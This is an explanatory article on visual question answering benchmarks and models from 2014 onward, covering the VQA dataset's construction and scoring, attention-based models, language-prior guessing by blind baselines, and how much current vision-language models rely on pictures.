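# Visual question answering in the 2010s: why early systems failed on common sense and were easy to spoof

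## The task, the first systems and how they were scored

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives a photograph and a free-form question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns a short answer, usually a single word or a number. The task combines computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images, and natural language processing, which deals with text. Researchers took it up from 2014 onwards, and for the rest of the decade most of them measured their progress on one dataset, also named VQA, and in the yearly competition that its makers ran. Scores rose steadily, but the systems often guessed from the wording of the question, and small changes to a question or picture that would not mislead a person could make them answer wrongly. These weaknesses stemmed largely from how researchers created the dataset, scored answers and built the systems.

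### Why questions and not captions

In the years just before VQA, the popular task joining vision and language was image captioning, in which a system writes a one-sentence description of a photograph. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), who introduced the VQA dataset in *VQA*, gave two reasons for moving on from captioning. The first was that a system could write a reasonable caption from a coarse idea of the scene and statistics about which words tend to follow which. The second was that nobody had a good automatic method of marking captions. A question can be about any detail, including one in the background, and a computer can check a one-word answer. Visual question answering also had a potential practical use, since blind people were already using an application to send photographs and questions about them to human helpers.

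To test whether captions leave out what questions ask for, the team gave people a question and a human-written caption but no picture. These people scored 57.47% on a sample of 3,000 questions, while people who saw the picture scored 83.30% on the main test questions. This is decent evidence that captions leave out a good deal, but weaker evidence that VQA measures understanding, because a machine might score well without the picture even if people need it.

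Two smaller projects had come first. *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) introduced DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 human-written questions and answers about 1,449 indoor photographs, with answers limited to colours, numbers and objects. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) described a test in which a vision system answered a computer-generated series of yes/no questions, while a human operator supplied the correct answers and threw out ambiguous questions. Stuart Geman, one of the test's designers, said in a Brown University announcement (2015) that researchers tend to "teach to the test", so it might be wise to change the test.

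### How VQA v1 was made

The first full version of the dataset, VQA v1, appeared in October 2015. It contains 204,721 photographs and 614,163 questions, three for each photograph. The photographs came from Microsoft's COCO collection, whose makers looked for everyday scenes with several objects. A companion set of 50,000 clip-art scenes, with 150,000 questions, let researchers work on reasoning without first solving object recognition, but nearly all later work used the photographs.

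Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the questions. Agrawal and colleagues wanted questions that were hard for machines and easy for people. In pilot studies, they asked workers for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and the robot version led to the most varied questions. In the final version, they told workers that the robot could already name and locate all the objects in the picture and recognise the type of scene, people's expressions, and the colours and textures of things. Workers had to "stump this smart robot" with a question any human could easily answer while looking at the picture. They could see the questions others had already written for the same picture, and were instructed to ask only questions that couldn't be answered without the picture.

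The workers did not follow these instructions very closely. About 9% of the questions begin with "what color", although the workers had been told that the robot knew colours, and another 10% begin with "how many". Other questions require more than naming a colour or counting, such as "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" or "Is this person expecting company?".

Ten workers other than the question's author then answered each question. They were told to reply with a brief phrase and leave out their opinions, and 89.32% of the answers are a single word. Yes/no questions make up 38.37% of the total and questions answered with a number 12.31%. The rest, roughly half, are categorized as "other". For the test photographs, researchers uploaded their system's answers to a server that returned a score. One portion of the test set, "test-dev", allowed unlimited submissions for development, and another,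 "test-standard", was used for published comparisons. In 2017 the team replaced VQA v1 with a larger, rebalanced version, VQA v2.

### VQA accuracy

Ten people looking at the same picture do not always give the same answer. One person's "tan" cat is another's "off-white" cat. On DAQUAR this had made scores hard to interpret, since people themselves matched the recorded answer only 50.2% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues dealt with it by giving credit according to how many of the ten people had given the system's answer:

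accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

An answer earns full credit if at least three people gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. Suppose ten people were asked "What color is the cat?", and five said "tan", three "off-white" and two "white". A system that answers "tan" or "off-white" scores 1, and one that answers "white" scores 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official scoring program also averages the score over all ten ways of choosing nine of the ten people. This is for consistency with the human scores, presumably because each person's answer is compared with the other nine. Two of the ten groups leave out someone who said "white", so only one such person remains and the score is 1/3. In the other eight groups, the score is 2/3. The average is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) ÷ 10 = 0.60. By the same arithmetic, "off-white" drops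 from 1 to 0.90, and an answer that only one person gave scores 0.30. An answer therefore needs four people to get full marks, although papers usually quote the simpler rule of three.

Before comparing answers, the program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation. It then counts only exact matches, so if most people wrote "happy", a system that answers "joyful" gets nothing unless somebody else wrote "joyful" too. The team rejected softer measures that reward words of similar meaning because they often treat "left" and "right" as similar. This seems a reasonable choice for one-word answers, and it made results from different laboratories easy to compare. But the score depends only on the final answer, so a system that recognises a tennis match from the players gets the same mark as one that has merely learned that "tennis" is a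 common answer to "What sport is this?"

### The standard model of 2015

The dataset came with a model that became the usual point of comparison. Agrawal and colleagues built it from existing parts, but most systems of the next few years followed their plan for combining them.

The model passes the picture through a convolutional neural network, which detects small visual patterns such as edges and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. The team used VGGNet, which other researchers had already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They used the activity of its last hidden layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, as a description of the whole picture. VGGNet stayed frozen, so training on questions and answers could change how the rest of the model used those numbers but not which visual patterns VGGNet detected.

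The question goes through an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes one word at a time and updates an internal memory after each. Each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. After the last word, the LSTM's memory holds 2,048 numbers that represent the whole question.

Two small trainable layers then convert the picture and question descriptions into vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the model multiplies each number in the picture vector by the corresponding number in the question vector. This lets the question filter the picture, because where the question's number is near zero, the corresponding picture feature has little effect, whatever its value. Joining the two vectors end to end instead scored about one point lower.

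The product goes into a classifier, another small network that outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 most common answers in the training and validation data. The model's answer is the one with the highest probability. Training adjusts everything except VGGNet to raise the probability of the answers people gave.

A model of this design answers a question by choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. The dataset contains more than 23,000 different one-word answers. The list covers 82.67% of the answers that people gave in the training and validation data, so the model cannot produce about one in six human answers. It cannot read an unusual name off a shop sign or combine familiar words into a new answer. "Black and white" is among the most common answers, but the design treats it as a separate category, no more related to "black" than to "pizza". The probabilities of the 1,000 answers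 must sum to one, so the model always ranks some answer highest, even if the question makes no sense for the picture. It can object to such a question only if a suitable objection is on the list.

None of this lowered benchmark scores much. Doubling the list to 2,000 answers raised test-dev accuracy by 0.40 points, from 57.75% to 58.15%. Rare answers made up little of the test set, so getting them right added little to the score. Most later systems kept a fixed list, some with 3,000 entries.

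### Attention and the models of 2016

A single vector for a whole image is poorly suited to questions about a small part of it. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a street scene and the question of what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle. The answer, "dogs", depends on a small area, which a single vector mixes with the rest of the scene.

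Their remedy was attention, a component that weights the regions of a picture according to the question. They took VGGNet's output from an earlier layer, one that still preserves the layout of the image, and so obtained a grid of 14 × 14 regions with a separate vector for each. For every region a small network combines the region's vector with the question vector and produces a score. A function known as softmax turns the 196 scores into positive weights p₁, p₂, … that sum to one. With vᵢ for the vector of region i and q for the question vector, the model then computes

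ṽ = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₁₉₆v₁₉₆, and u = ṽ + q

ṽ is the average of the region vectors when all the weights are equal, and nearly the vector of a single region when that region's weight is close to 1. "Stacked" refers to a second round of weighting, in which u replaces the question. In the bicycle example, the first round spread the weight over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs, and the second concentrated it on the dogs. Adding a third round brought no further improvement.

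The model learned its attention weights only from whether they helped produce the recorded answer, not from labels marking the right regions. A map of the weights therefore does not prove that the answer rests on the right evidence. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of their model's mistakes on COCO-QA, another dataset, whose questions a program had generated from captions. The attention was on the wrong region in 22 cases and on the right region in 42, so finding the region was apparently the smaller part of the problem. The remaining cases involved ambiguous questions or faulty labels.

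Attention improved accuracy on VQA v1 by less than the first comparison suggested. The stacked attention model scored 58.9% on test-standard, nearly five points above the 54.1% of the VQA team's first LSTM model. But an improved version of that LSTM model, with a second LSTM layer, rescaled image vectors and no attention, reached 58.16%, less than one point behind. The attention model's remaining advantage was on "other" questions, where it scored about three points higher, while it did slightly worse on yes/no questions.

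Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, extended the idea to the words of the question. Their model compares every word with every image region and uses the comparisons to assign weights to both. It does this for single words, short phrases and the whole question. In their example, asking how many horses are in a picture means the same as asking how many the viewer can see, and the opening words "how many horses" carry nearly all of that meaning. They argued that a model that gives those words the most weight should be less sensitive to the rest of the wording. Their benchmark scores did not test this, because VQA v1 does not pair questions with paraphrases. Co-attention raised the best earlier result on that benchmark from 60.3% to 60.5%, and replacing VGGNet with ResNet, a newer and deeper image network, raised it to 62.1%.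 An earlier attention model that also used ResNet scored only 59.5%, so the new design contributed something, though it is hard to say how much.

The remaining idea was to change the multiplication step. An element-by-element product multiplies the tenth number of the picture vector only by the tenth number of the question vector. Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, wanted to multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives the outer product. For two vectors of 2,048 numbers, this produces about 4.2 million products, and a classifier that used them to choose among 3,000 answers would need 12.5 billion adjustable weights, far too many at the time. Their method approximates the outer product. It scatters the entries of each vector at random over 16,000 slots, with random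 plus and minus signs, and then combines the two scattered vectors by convolution. A known theorem guarantees that the result equals the scattered version of the full outer product, so the model never has to compute the 4.2 million products.

Their comparisons are useful because each changed only one part of the model. With ResNet features and no attention, the element-by-element product scored 58.57% and compact bilinear pooling 59.83%, a gain of 1.26 points. Adding attention to compact bilinear pooling raised its score by another 2.67 points. Switching from VGGNet to ResNet had raised the element-by-element product's score by 2.6 points, about as much as attention added. A combination of seven such models, some trained on extra data, scored 66.5% on test-standard in the 2016 VQA challenge, against 64.8% for the runner-up.

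Careful training also mattered. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) described a fairly plain system with an LSTM, ResNet features, ordinary attention and a fixed answer list. It scored 64.6% on VQA v1 without additional data, slightly better than the more elaborate competing designs.

### Machine scores and human scores

The table gives VQA accuracy in percent for the photographs of VQA v1. The machine scores are for test-dev, so the totals differ slightly from the test-standard figures. The human scores are for test-standard.

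| | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, Agrawal and colleagues | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| Stacked attention, Yang and colleagues | 79.3 | 36.6 | 46.1 | 58.7 |
| Co-attention with ResNet, Lu and colleagues | 79.7 | 38.7 | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| Bilinear pooling, seven models, Fukui and colleagues | 83.4 | 39.8 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| People who saw the picture | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 | 83.3 |

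Nearly all the progress in 2016 was on questions in the "other" category, while accuracy on counting questions hardly improved. The bilinear models were still more than 43 points behind people on questions with numerical answers, and counting questions leave little room for disagreement over wording.

This is hard to see in the overall figure, which averages over all questions. Roughly 38% of them were yes/no questions, and the standard model scored 80.5% on those, which accounts for about 31 of its 58 points. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) complained more generally that scores on the datasets of the period were inflated and depended mainly on the easier questions.

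The human score of 83.30% understates how often people were right. They gave an average of 2.7 different answers per question, often with much the same meaning, and exact matching counted the less common wordings against them. A perfect system could in principle beat the human score by always choosing the most popular wording, and a system trained on hundreds of thousands of these answers has some advantage over a person in knowing which wording that is. Even so, the VQA team's own best model scored only 58.16% on test-standard, and a version of it that never received the picture could earn most of those points.

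## Answering from the question alone

The version without the picture scored 50.39% on test-dev, against 57.75% for the full model. Researchers call a model that receives only the question a blind baseline, and they use it to measure how often guessing gives the right answer. Such a model relies on the language prior, which is the probability of each answer given the question alone, written P(a | q), where a is the answer and q the question. This differs from P(a), the overall frequency of an answer. "Yes" is the most common answer in VQA v1, but nobody would guess it for "What color is the cat?" Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that making all answers equally common would therefore not stop the guessing, because the words of a question would still narrow down its answer.

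### How far guessing went on VQA v1

Agrawal and colleagues tried several ways of guessing without the picture. The simplest was to answer "yes" to every question. A slightly better method sorted questions by their opening words, such as "how many" or "what color", and gave the most common training answer for each type. The question-only LSTM read the whole question and had nearly the same design as the full model, but received no picture. Three people also answered each question without seeing the picture. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent, on test-dev for the automated methods and on test-standard for the people.

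| | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 29.66 |
| Commonest answer for the question type | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 | 37.54 |
| Question-only LSTM | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 | 50.39 |
| Full model, with the picture | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 | 57.75 |
| People without the picture | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 | 40.81 |

The blind LSTM's score was 87% of the full model's. The full model may still have used the picture on questions it could have guessed, so this does not mean it guessed 87% of its right answers. But a score of 50% on this benchmark was no evidence that a system used the picture at all. The picture helped most in the "other" category, where it added 13 points. It added only about two points on yes/no questions and two on questions with numerical answers. On numerical questions, the full model scored just one point higher than always giving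 the most common answer for each question type.

Always answering "yes" scored 70.81% on yes/no questions, although only 58.83% of people's yes/no answers in the training data were "yes". The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference, because it can give full marks for either answer when people disagree. For example, a system that answers "yes" still gets full marks if six people say "no" and four say "yes".

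People without the picture scored 40.81%, almost ten points worse than the blind LSTM, and on yes/no questions they did worse than the rule of always saying "yes". They had only common sense to go on, whereas the LSTM had learned from hundreds of thousands of questions and answers what people asked and answered in this particular dataset. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that people gave quite different colours, numbers and even proportions of "yes" and "no" when they could not see the picture. The human score is therefore a poor estimate of how well a machine can do by guessing.

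The team had foreseen some of this and also made a multiple-choice version of the task, with 18 options per question. The wrong options included answers people had given without seeing the picture, so that common sense alone would not be enough to choose correctly. The blind LSTM scored 55.88% on this version and the full model 62.70%, so these options did little to separate the two models.

### Where the picture helped

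The overall scores hide large differences between types of question. Agrawal and colleagues broke the scores down by question type for a simpler model, which represents a question as a bag of words. It records which of 1,000 common words occur in the question, but not their order. They added 30 entries for the most common first, second and third words because a question's opening words were strongly correlated with its answer. This model scored 48.09% without the picture and 52.64% with it.

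| Question begins | Share of all questions | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| what sport | 0.81 | 37.96 | 81.12 |
| what animal | 0.53 | 23.12 | 59.70 |
| what is | 13.84 | 23.57 | 34.28 |
| what color | 8.98 | 33.37 | 43.53 |
| is there | 3.60 | 86.50 | 86.37 |
| is the | 10.16 | 70.76 | 69.87 |
| how many | 10.28 | 43.78 | 40.33 |
| why | 1.20 | 16.24 | 13.94 |

The picture helped most when the answer was a property of the whole scene. VGGNet's description of a photograph captures a tennis court or a large animal, which dominates the image, much better than it captures the number of chairs in a room. But questions about sports and animals made up little more than 1% of the total. Of the 21 question types for which the team gave results, seven had lower scores with the picture than without it, and those seven accounted for about 36% of all questions.

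One likely reason the picture made the model worse is that it added 4,096 numbers to the input. When those numbers carry little information about the answer, the model has more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data, so it does slightly worse on new questions. The stronger LSTM model was less affected, judging by its two-point gains on yes/no and numerical questions, but those gains were still small.

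### Three sources of the prior

Some of the regularities that make guessing possible are facts about the world. Bananas are usually yellow, and Agrawal and colleagues used "What color is the banana?" as their example of a question that a model can answer without looking. These regularities hold outside any one dataset, so guesses based on them will often be right in real use too. The guesses fail on exceptions such as a green banana, which may be the cases where someone most needs the answer.

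Other biases come from what photographers tend to shoot and what dataset builders choose to include. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) reported in *Yin and Yang* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the VQA v1 questions that begin "What sport is", and "white" to 23% of those that begin "What color are the". Tennis is much more common in the COCO photographs than in sport as a whole. They also noted that giraffes in COCO usually stand in grass next to a tree, so a captioning system that recognises only the giraffe can safely mention the grass and the tree.

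People who answered without seeing the picture scored 17.86% on "what sport" questions, less than half the blind bag-of-words model's 37.96%, presumably because they did not know how common tennis was in COCO. They came closer to the model on colour questions, where general knowledge is more useful, scoring 28.71% against 33.37%.

The two sources often mix. The most common answer to "how many" questions is "2", partly because many things come in pairs and partly because of how people compose photographs. Agrawal and colleagues found that "2" made up 26% of all numerical answers, while Goyal and colleagues found that it was correct for 39% of questions beginning "How many".

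The remaining source is how the makers of VQA collected the questions. Workers wrote them while looking at the photograph, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless they can see one. Goyal and colleagues, who credit Zhang and colleagues with the observation, call this visual priming bias. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture, gives a VQA accuracy of 87%.

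Visual priming is the least useful of these regularities outside the benchmark. A blind person who photographs a room to find out whether there is a clock in it has not seen the clock first, so "yes" should be a much worse guess. A model that learned to answer "yes" from the questions of Mechanical Turk workers, who had seen the images, will also do so for people who ask because they do not know.

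### Why training produces guessing

The VQA models learned by minimising cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a model's probabilities match the recorded answers. For a question q and picture features v, the loss is

−log p(a | q, v)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer a. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the examples.

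The model can't distinguish between examples that have the same question and the same picture features. Let f(a) be the share of such examples with answer a, and p(a) the probability the model assigns to that answer. The average loss on these examples is −Σ f(a) log p(a), which by Gibbs' inequality is lowest when p(a) = f(a) for every answer. The model therefore does best by reproducing the frequencies of the answers given its inputs. If the picture features are the same for two chairs as for five, these reduce to the frequencies given the question, which are the language prior, so the training objective rewards guessing from the question alone.

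A small invented dataset shows how this works and how much a guesser can earn. It has 100 questions, and everyone agrees on the answers:

- 40 questions begin "Is there a". The answer to 32 of them is "yes" and to 8 "no".
- 20 begin "How many". The answers are "2" (8 questions), "1" (6), "3" (4) and "4" (2).
- 40 begin "What color is". Ten are about bananas, and the answer is always "yellow". Of the other 30, the answer is "white" to 12 and red, blue or green to six each.

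Suppose the picture features carry no information about number. On the "How many" questions, a model that gives the four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.28, using natural logarithms. Giving each answer 0.25 raises the loss to 1.39, and giving "2" a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each raises it to 2.78. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the model towards the true frequencies. But the model outputs only its most probable answer, which makes its answers more one-sided than the data it learned from. It answers "2" to all 20 questions, although this is right for only 8.

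The expected score of the best possible guesser is

Σ P(q) × max P(a | q)

where the sum runs over the questions and the maximum over the answers. Always saying "yes" earns 32% on this dataset. A guesser that knows only the opening words answers "yes", "2" and "white", and earns 32 + 8 + 12 = 52%. One that also reads the word "banana" gains another ten points and reaches 62%. The same three steps appear in the results on VQA v1, where the scores rose from 29.66% to 37.54% and then to 50.39% as the guesser used more of the question.

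How much does training reward a model for looking? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) give an exact answer in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They compare the best possible model that uses the picture with the best possible one that ignores it:

loss without the picture − loss with the picture = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between answer and picture, which measures how much, on average, the picture reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. For the ten bananas it is zero, so nothing in training leads the model to use the picture. Ahmed and colleagues were considering models of the 2020s, but the equation requires only cross-entropy loss, so it also holds for those of 2015.

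The argument explains why models guessed where their picture features were weak, but not why the features were weak. Wherever the features do carry information about the answer, using them lowers the loss, so training rewards it. The 43-point gain on "what sport" questions shows that models learned to use the picture features when doing so was easy and useful.

The mistakes of trained models fit this account. In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) examined models' wrong answers on VQA v1. When models that received the picture, including the 2016 co-attention model, got "how many" questions wrong, they mostly answered "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most common answers in the training data. Guo and colleagues argue that without a language prior the wrong answers would be spread much more evenly. This seems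 too strong for counting, because most of the true counts are small, so a model that used the picture but miscounted by one would also often give 1, 2 or 3 as a wrong answer.

They also proposed a language prior score to measure the effect. For each answer to each type of question, they multiply the model's error rate when it gives that answer by σ(s), where s is the answer's share of the training data and σ is the sigmoid function. The model's score is the average of these products. Because σ turns shares between 0 and 1 into weights between 0.50 and 0.73, a very common answer counts at most about one and a half times as much as a very rare one. The score therefore depends mainly on how often the model is wrong, and only a little on whether its wrong answers are the common ones.

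### Current models without the picture

Vision-language models, the large models pretrained on pictures and text that replaced these systems, can guess from far more than the answers in one dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut, meaning regularities that let a model answer correctly without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what a model learned in pretraining, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. Statistical shortcuts come from patterns in a benchmark's own questions and answers, as in VQA v1.

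A model's knowledge can greatly raise its score on MMMU, a widely used benchmark of expert-level questions with pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. In the LLaVA-OneVision family of models, replacing a small language model with a large one raised the MMMU score more than adding the pictures did. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, tested five smaller commercial and open models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without pictures. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Yuan and colleagues discarded 40.7% of all the questions because the models answered them correctly too often, in most cases more than half the time. A model may legitimately know enough to answer an examination question without its diagram, but its correct answer is then not evidence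 that it can interpret the diagram.

Statistical shortcuts also persist. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a recent benchmark about spatial relations in videos, have the answer "2". To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, Brown and colleagues divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been tested. This training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. It did not raise the score on MMMU, which supports the view that success without the images there comes from knowledge. A model can also benefit without seeing any test questions. Training a video model on 10,000 new questions made from the same templates raised its VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

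A medical example comes even closer to the blind LSTM of 2015. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they compared it with. It also beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average, though, as in the 2015 comparison, the people had not studied the dataset as the model had.

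Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. They report that the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when they received no pictures. For three of the benchmarks, they also give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without pictures, and by those counts the share is lower, between 47% and 75%. For example, on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without pictures, compared with 76% with them. Chance also inflates these ratios, because a model that picks at random gets 25% on questions with four options and 50% on the yes/no questions in one of the other benchmarks.

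The wording of the request mattered too. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the question as if there were a picture. They suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though it can see, but this is a conjecture because they did not examine the inside of the model. Still, the result means that a blind test may underestimate how well a model can guess if it tells the model that the picture is missing.

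How much a current model can guess without the picture depends heavily on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions from ten datasets, with and without the pictures. On MicroVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about microscope images, average accuracy was 57% without the picture and 60% with it. Adding the picture raised accuracy from 12% to 89% on DocVQA, where the answer usually appears in a scanned document, and from 9% to 84% on TextVQA, which is about writing in photographs. These figures are rough because one model often returned nothing and a length limit cut off some answers. On the document and text questions, the models also frequently replied that they needed the picture. The fixed answer lists of the 2010s left little room for such replies.

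The same data can easily make the problem look worse than it is. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the picture. But if all five had picked options at random, at least one would have been right on about 70%. Asadi and colleagues use this criterion to remove compromised questions, so they probably removed some that a model had answered correctly by luck. On open-ended questions, where luck plays little part, the proportion was 17.5%.

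Some benchmarks leave little room for guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without the picture on a benchmark that controls how each question is phrased. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that seven open models fell to near chance on three benchmarks when a black image replaced the picture. The questions in one of these, POPE, are about whether a certain object is in the picture, like the "Do you see a" questions of 2015. But in the sample Lan and colleagues used, the answer was "yes" to 149 of 300 questions, so always saying "yes" earned about 50%, compared with 87% on the 2015 questions.

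## How little of the picture and the question the systems used

A blind baseline's score shows how well a model can guess the answers from a dataset's questions alone, but a separate model trained on questions and pictures together may learn something different from the same data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a student who studies only examples with the relevant part cut out, and so has to learn tricks for guessing the answer. Another student who gets the complete examples could learn the same tricks, but may also learn to do the task properly.

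Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a model ignores part of its input when it could score well without it. They used a text task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that received only the second sentence was right 70% of the time. They then took examples that were easy to guess from the second sentence and rewrote the first so that the right answer changed. A model trained on both sentences gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42% for the sixth. So this model mostly used the first sentence, although it could have scored well without it. VQA models could still have ignored much of the picture or question, but only a direct test could show whether they did.

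Taking the picture away from a trained model is a poor test of how much the model uses it, because the model has never trained on such input and may behave oddly for that reason alone. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead swapped in a picture from another example. On VQA v2, two pretrained models from 2021 and 2022 changed their answers about 64% of the time when the picture changed and 89% of the time when the question did. The figure for questions is bound to be high, since even a model that can't see the picture will change its answer if "How many" becomes "What color". The figure for pictures should be below 100%, because the old answer is sometimes still right. This was true of four of the 25 picture swaps the team checked by hand, so a perfect model would have changed about 84% of its answers.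 On these rough figures, about one answer in five stayed the same when it should have changed.

### Three tests of the 2016 models

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) was an earlier, broader study of this kind, done while VQA v1 was still the standard benchmark. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, who were all on the team that created the dataset, examined the improved LSTM model without attention (the "plain" model below), the co-attention model of Lu and colleagues, and the compact bilinear pooling model that won the 2016 challenge. They trained the models on the training questions only and tested them on the validation set, so the accuracy figures are lower than those on the official test set.

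| | Plain | Co-attention | Bilinear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full question (%) | 54.13 | 57.02 | 60.36 |
| Questions with the final answer after half the words (%) | 40 | 49 | 45 |
| Repeated questions with one answer for at least half the pictures (%) | 56 | 42 | 40 |
| Correlation of accuracy with distance from training examples | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| Correlation of accuracy with unfamiliarity of the right answer | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.47 |

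To test how much of the question mattered, researchers gave each model the opening words, then added the rest from left to right. After half the words, the plain model already gave its final answer to 40% of the questions. Half a question can be enough. When asked "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model correctly settled on "grass" once it reached the word "surface". But its accuracy after half the words was only about 37%, roughly the same as always giving the most common answer for each question type on the test set.

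Two of the paper's examples show that a model could score well on the benchmark with an answer it had settled on within the first few words of the question. For "Is there a tram to the west of where the people are?", the plain model answered "yes" from the third word onwards. The most common human answer was "no", but enough people had said "yes" for the model to get full marks. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", it answered "2" from the second word onwards and scored 90%, although the most common answer was "3".

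The attention models settled on their answers sooner. The co-attention model had its final answer to 49% of the questions after half the words, and on yes/no questions it reached its full accuracy after only the first few. Some of this may be by design, since Lu and colleagues wanted the most meaningful words to get the most weight. But the first few words of a yes/no question rarely reveal what it is about, and on average the model's accuracy did not improve when it read the rest. In tests that removed one class of word at a time, question words such as "what" and "how" affected the answers most and pronouns least. The section on altered questions describes a 2018 study that took word deletion further.

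To test how much the models used the picture, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh took the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different pictures in the validation set. They counted how often each model gave its most common answer to each question. The plain model gave the same answer for at least half the pictures on 56% of the questions, compared with 42% for the co-attention model and 40% for the bilinear pooling model.

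A perfect system would also repeat itself on some of these questions. Because of visual priming, "snow" was always the right answer to "What covers the ground?" On the questions where the plain model gave one answer to just over half the pictures, its accuracy was 56%, slightly above its overall average. The share of questions on which it repeated itself, also 56%, therefore doesn't measure error. The two models with attention varied their answers more than the plain one, and this comparison is more informative because all three answered the same questions about the same pictures.

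The study also tested the plain and co-attention models with one real input at a time, first the picture with an average question vector, then the question with an average picture vector. Supplying the real question changed about 40% more answers than supplying the real picture did.

### Nearest neighbours and the green cone

The remaining test examined how well models handled novel examples. A model that has learned to combine information from the image and the question should cope with new combinations, while one that mainly repeats the answers to similar training examples should do worse the further a test example is from anything in training.

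To measure this distance, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh used the model's own vectors. Just before the classifier, each model has merged the picture and question into one vector, h. For every test example they found the k training examples with the closest vectors, h₁ to hₖ, and took the average distance:

d = (‖h − h₁‖ + … + ‖h − hₖ‖) ÷ k

They used this form for the plain model and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the vectors, for the other two. They then correlated d with accuracy. For the plain model the correlation was −0.41, so accuracy tended to fall as distance grew. The square of this is 0.17, so distance accounts for about a sixth of the variation in accuracy. For each model they chose the k that gave the strongest correlation (50, 15 and 1), which slightly inflates the results.

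The plain model failed to answer "wedding" when asked "What type of reception is being attended?" The training examples nearest to this question were about things like exercise equipment and dessert. They were at distances of about 15, compared with about 9 for questions the model answered correctly. Distance alone identified 67.5% of the plain model's mistakes, and the researchers suggested that a system could use it to decline questions too unlike its training data. The usefulness of this would also depend on how many correct answers the system would withhold.

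A test example can closely resemble training examples and still need a different answer. Researchers measured this difference by comparing the right answer with those of the most similar training examples, using Word2Vec, a method that gives words with similar uses similar vectors. Accuracy tended to fall as the answers differed more, with a correlation of −0.62 for both the plain and co-attention models and −0.47 for bilinear pooling. These correlations were stronger than those for unfamiliar questions and pictures, which bilinear pooling had handled well.

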